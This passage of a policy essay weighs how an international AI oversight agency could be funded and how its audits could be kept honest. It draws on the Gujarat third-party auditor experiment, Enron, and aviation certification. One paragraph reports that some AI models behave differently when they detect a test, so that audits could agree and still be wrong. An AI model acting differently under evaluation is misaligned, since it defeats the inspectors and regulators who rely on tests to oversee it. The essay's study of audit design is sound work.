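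A fee on the developer could easily cover the audit of the hypothetical 90-day training run. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists outside tests that lasted from eight days to three weeks. Suppose ten inspectors spend three weeks on each of three checkpoints and another three on the finished model. Their time would cost about $600,000, and four rounds of tests at $500,000 each would bring the total to $2.6 million, or 3% of the $86 million the developer would pay to rent the chips. A start-up selling a health assistant in one small country could not afford a similar fee, so the agency would have to charge such applicants less or nothing.

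Grants and fees fund WHO prequalification. Donors, chiefly the Gates Foundation and the health fund Unitaid, long paid for most of it. Since 2017 manufacturers have paid more of the cost, through a fee for each application and an annual fee for each listed product. Having both sources protects the programme from losing all its funding at once, but it did not prevent the staff cuts of 2025. The WHO also loses an annual fee whenever it removes a product. The effect is probably slight for one tablet among hundreds, but a single developer might pay a tenth of an AI agency's fees.

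A levy on computing would spread the cost over the whole industry. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds similarly collect from every company that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a member state in a year, and can pay out up to roughly $280 million for a single spill. Some governments regularly fail to report who received the oil, so the funds can't send a bill. Governments that want to attract data centres might be equally slow to report chips.

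The agency could also charge for each hour that chips run under its supervision, much as overflight fees paid for Somalia's air traffic service. A charge of one cent per chip-hour would add only 0.5% to the assumed rent of $2. But the agency would lose income whenever a site closed or lost its licence. It would also have a financial reason to stay, as ICAO's project in Somalia did.

| Source | What it would take to raise $100 million a year |
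|---|---|
| Dues on the UN's scale | $42 million from the United States and China |
| Grants | 26 donors as generous as USAID was in 2024 |
| Applicants' fees | Almost 40 training runs like the invented one |
| Levy of 0.1% on chip rental | About 285 data centres of 20,000 chips, fully rented |
| One cent per supervised chip-hour | About 57 such data centres |

Few client states host large data centres, so fees, levies and hourly charges couldn't pay for the whole agency in its early years. Dues would have to cover the core staff, preferably with amounts fixed for several years and a reserve to cover late payments. Companies could pay for audits of their own projects, but the agency would need a way to take their money without letting them choose or reward their inspectors.

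### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether payment biases audits comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a two-year experiment there with the state's environmental regulator, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The regulator required certain polluting factories to submit an audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the customer.

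The researchers picked about half of the 473 factories in the sample at random for a new system, and the rest kept the old one. Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, and the auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover a proper audit. Independent engineers then revisited some of the factories and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

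Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories broke the limit for particulate matter, while independent measurements put the figure at 59%. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to pass a reading that should have failed. Firms that audited some factories under each system reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that the incentives were more at fault than the auditors' character or skill.

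The factories also polluted less than those under the old system, by 0.21 standard deviations, and the heaviest polluters accounted for most of the drop. They had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator could close them or cut off their water and electricity. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors in its rules.

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central pool or the repeat visits. A government that copied only the cheapest part might see a much smaller improvement than Gujarat did.

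### What AI auditors could copy

The Illinois audits will resemble Gujarat's old system, because developers will hire their own auditors, who will want the contract again the following year. The international agency could avoid this problem. Developers would pay their fees into a pool, and the agency would choose qualified inspectors by lot and pay them the same salary whatever they found. A different team would repeat part of the work.

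Repeat checks would work best at data centres, where a second team can recount the chips and compare the customer records with the power readings. Two honest teams should get nearly the same answer.

Repeating an audit to check the inspectors' work is harder with AI models. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of succeeding at each of 100 tasks. Two honest teams that each ran the test once could get results up to 14 percentage points apart by chance. An agency that cut inspectors' pay over a ten-point gap would often punish people who had done nothing wrong. If each team ran every task eight times, chance gaps would shrink to about 5 points, but computing would cost eight times as much. The second team would also need the same version of the model, so the developer would have to keep a copy of every version the agency tested.

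Unlike factories, some AI models behave differently when they detect a test. If auditors and the engineers repeating their checks both used tests that a model could recognise, their results could agree and still be wrong. Repeat checks would catch careless or dishonest inspectors but do little about faults in the tests themselves.

Testers also need access from developers, as well as money. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluator METR, told Axios that this access is voluntary, so "you have to stay on their good side". Some testers have to share a connection with others, which limits how many questions they can send. A central pool of fees wouldn't fix either problem, but the terms of the host state's licence could. If the licence also required the developer to supply the computing power for the tests, the developer would bear most of the cost of the tests without any money going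 to the inspectors.

Gujarat had hundreds of factories and many auditors, while frontier AI has a handful of developers and few people able to test their models. If the agency drew at random from three qualified teams, the developer would still have a good idea of who was coming. Inspectors might also hope for a job at the company, where they could earn several times as much. The agency could make departing inspectors wait, say, a year before joining a developer they had inspected, but a longer ban would discourage good people from applying.

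### An agency that certifies its own work

The agency would have a conflict of interest even if no company paid it. Under the plan by Trager and colleagues, it would certify states' oversight of AI while doing much of that work itself for states that asked. If it found such a state failing, it would often be reporting its own failure. It might also lose income if a data centre then lost its customers and no longer needed inspecting.

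Accountants have faced a similar problem. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid the firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million to audit its accounts and $27 million for other services, including consulting. Enron's accounts proved to be false, and both companies collapsed. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. No one can say how much the consulting fees influenced Andersen, but few people afterwards were willing to rely on the firm's assurance that they had not.

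Suppose the agency's inspectors overlook an unlicensed training run in a client state, and the state's certificate comes up for renewal a year later. A useful remedy would make someone more likely to discover and report the mistake.

The cheapest remedy is to put inspectors and certifiers in separate departments, but they would still share a director and a budget. If the certifiers found a training run that the inspectors had missed, the director could be tempted to correct the records quietly and renew the certificate. Separate departments would be better than nothing, mostly because certifiers would have a formal right to object.

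Publishing who did the work would also be cheap. A certificate could state that the agency itself had inspected the country's data centres, so importing countries could ask for more evidence. This wouldn't uncover the missed run, but it would stop anyone from mistaking the certificate for an independent opinion.

Other regulators could review the agency, much as experts from countries in the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) assess other member countries. These reviewers would have less reason than the agency to hide its mistakes. But few countries have suitable experts, and British or European reviewers might hesitate to fail an agency their governments had helped found. A government that disliked the agency could also use the review to attack it.

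A separate certifying organisation would deal with the conflict more directly. Aviation already works this way. Outsiders judge whether the Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority's supervision meets ICAO's standards. In 2020 the US Federal Aviation Administration, which had no work of its own to defend, concluded that the supervision fell short and lowered the safety rating of the authority's six member countries.

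The certifier would still need to visit data centres as well as check paperwork. Suppose the agency inspects sixty data centres and misses a serious problem at six of them. If the certifier rechecks six of the sixty at random, it has a 48% chance of visiting at least one of the six with a missed problem. If it rechecks fifteen, the chance is 84%. At $200,000 a visit, fifteen visits would cost $3 million, or 3% of the agency's budget. The certifier could also ask a few operators to plant false entries in their records, to see whether the agency's inspectors notice.

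This is the best of the remedies, and its cost is modest. Staffing would be harder, because the certifier would compete with the agency for the same few experts. For the first few years, the certifier could borrow inspectors from national institutes and excuse them from cases involving their own country's companies. Member states would have to fund it directly, because if its budget came from the agency, it would be paid by the body it checks, as auditors in Gujarat were before the experiment.
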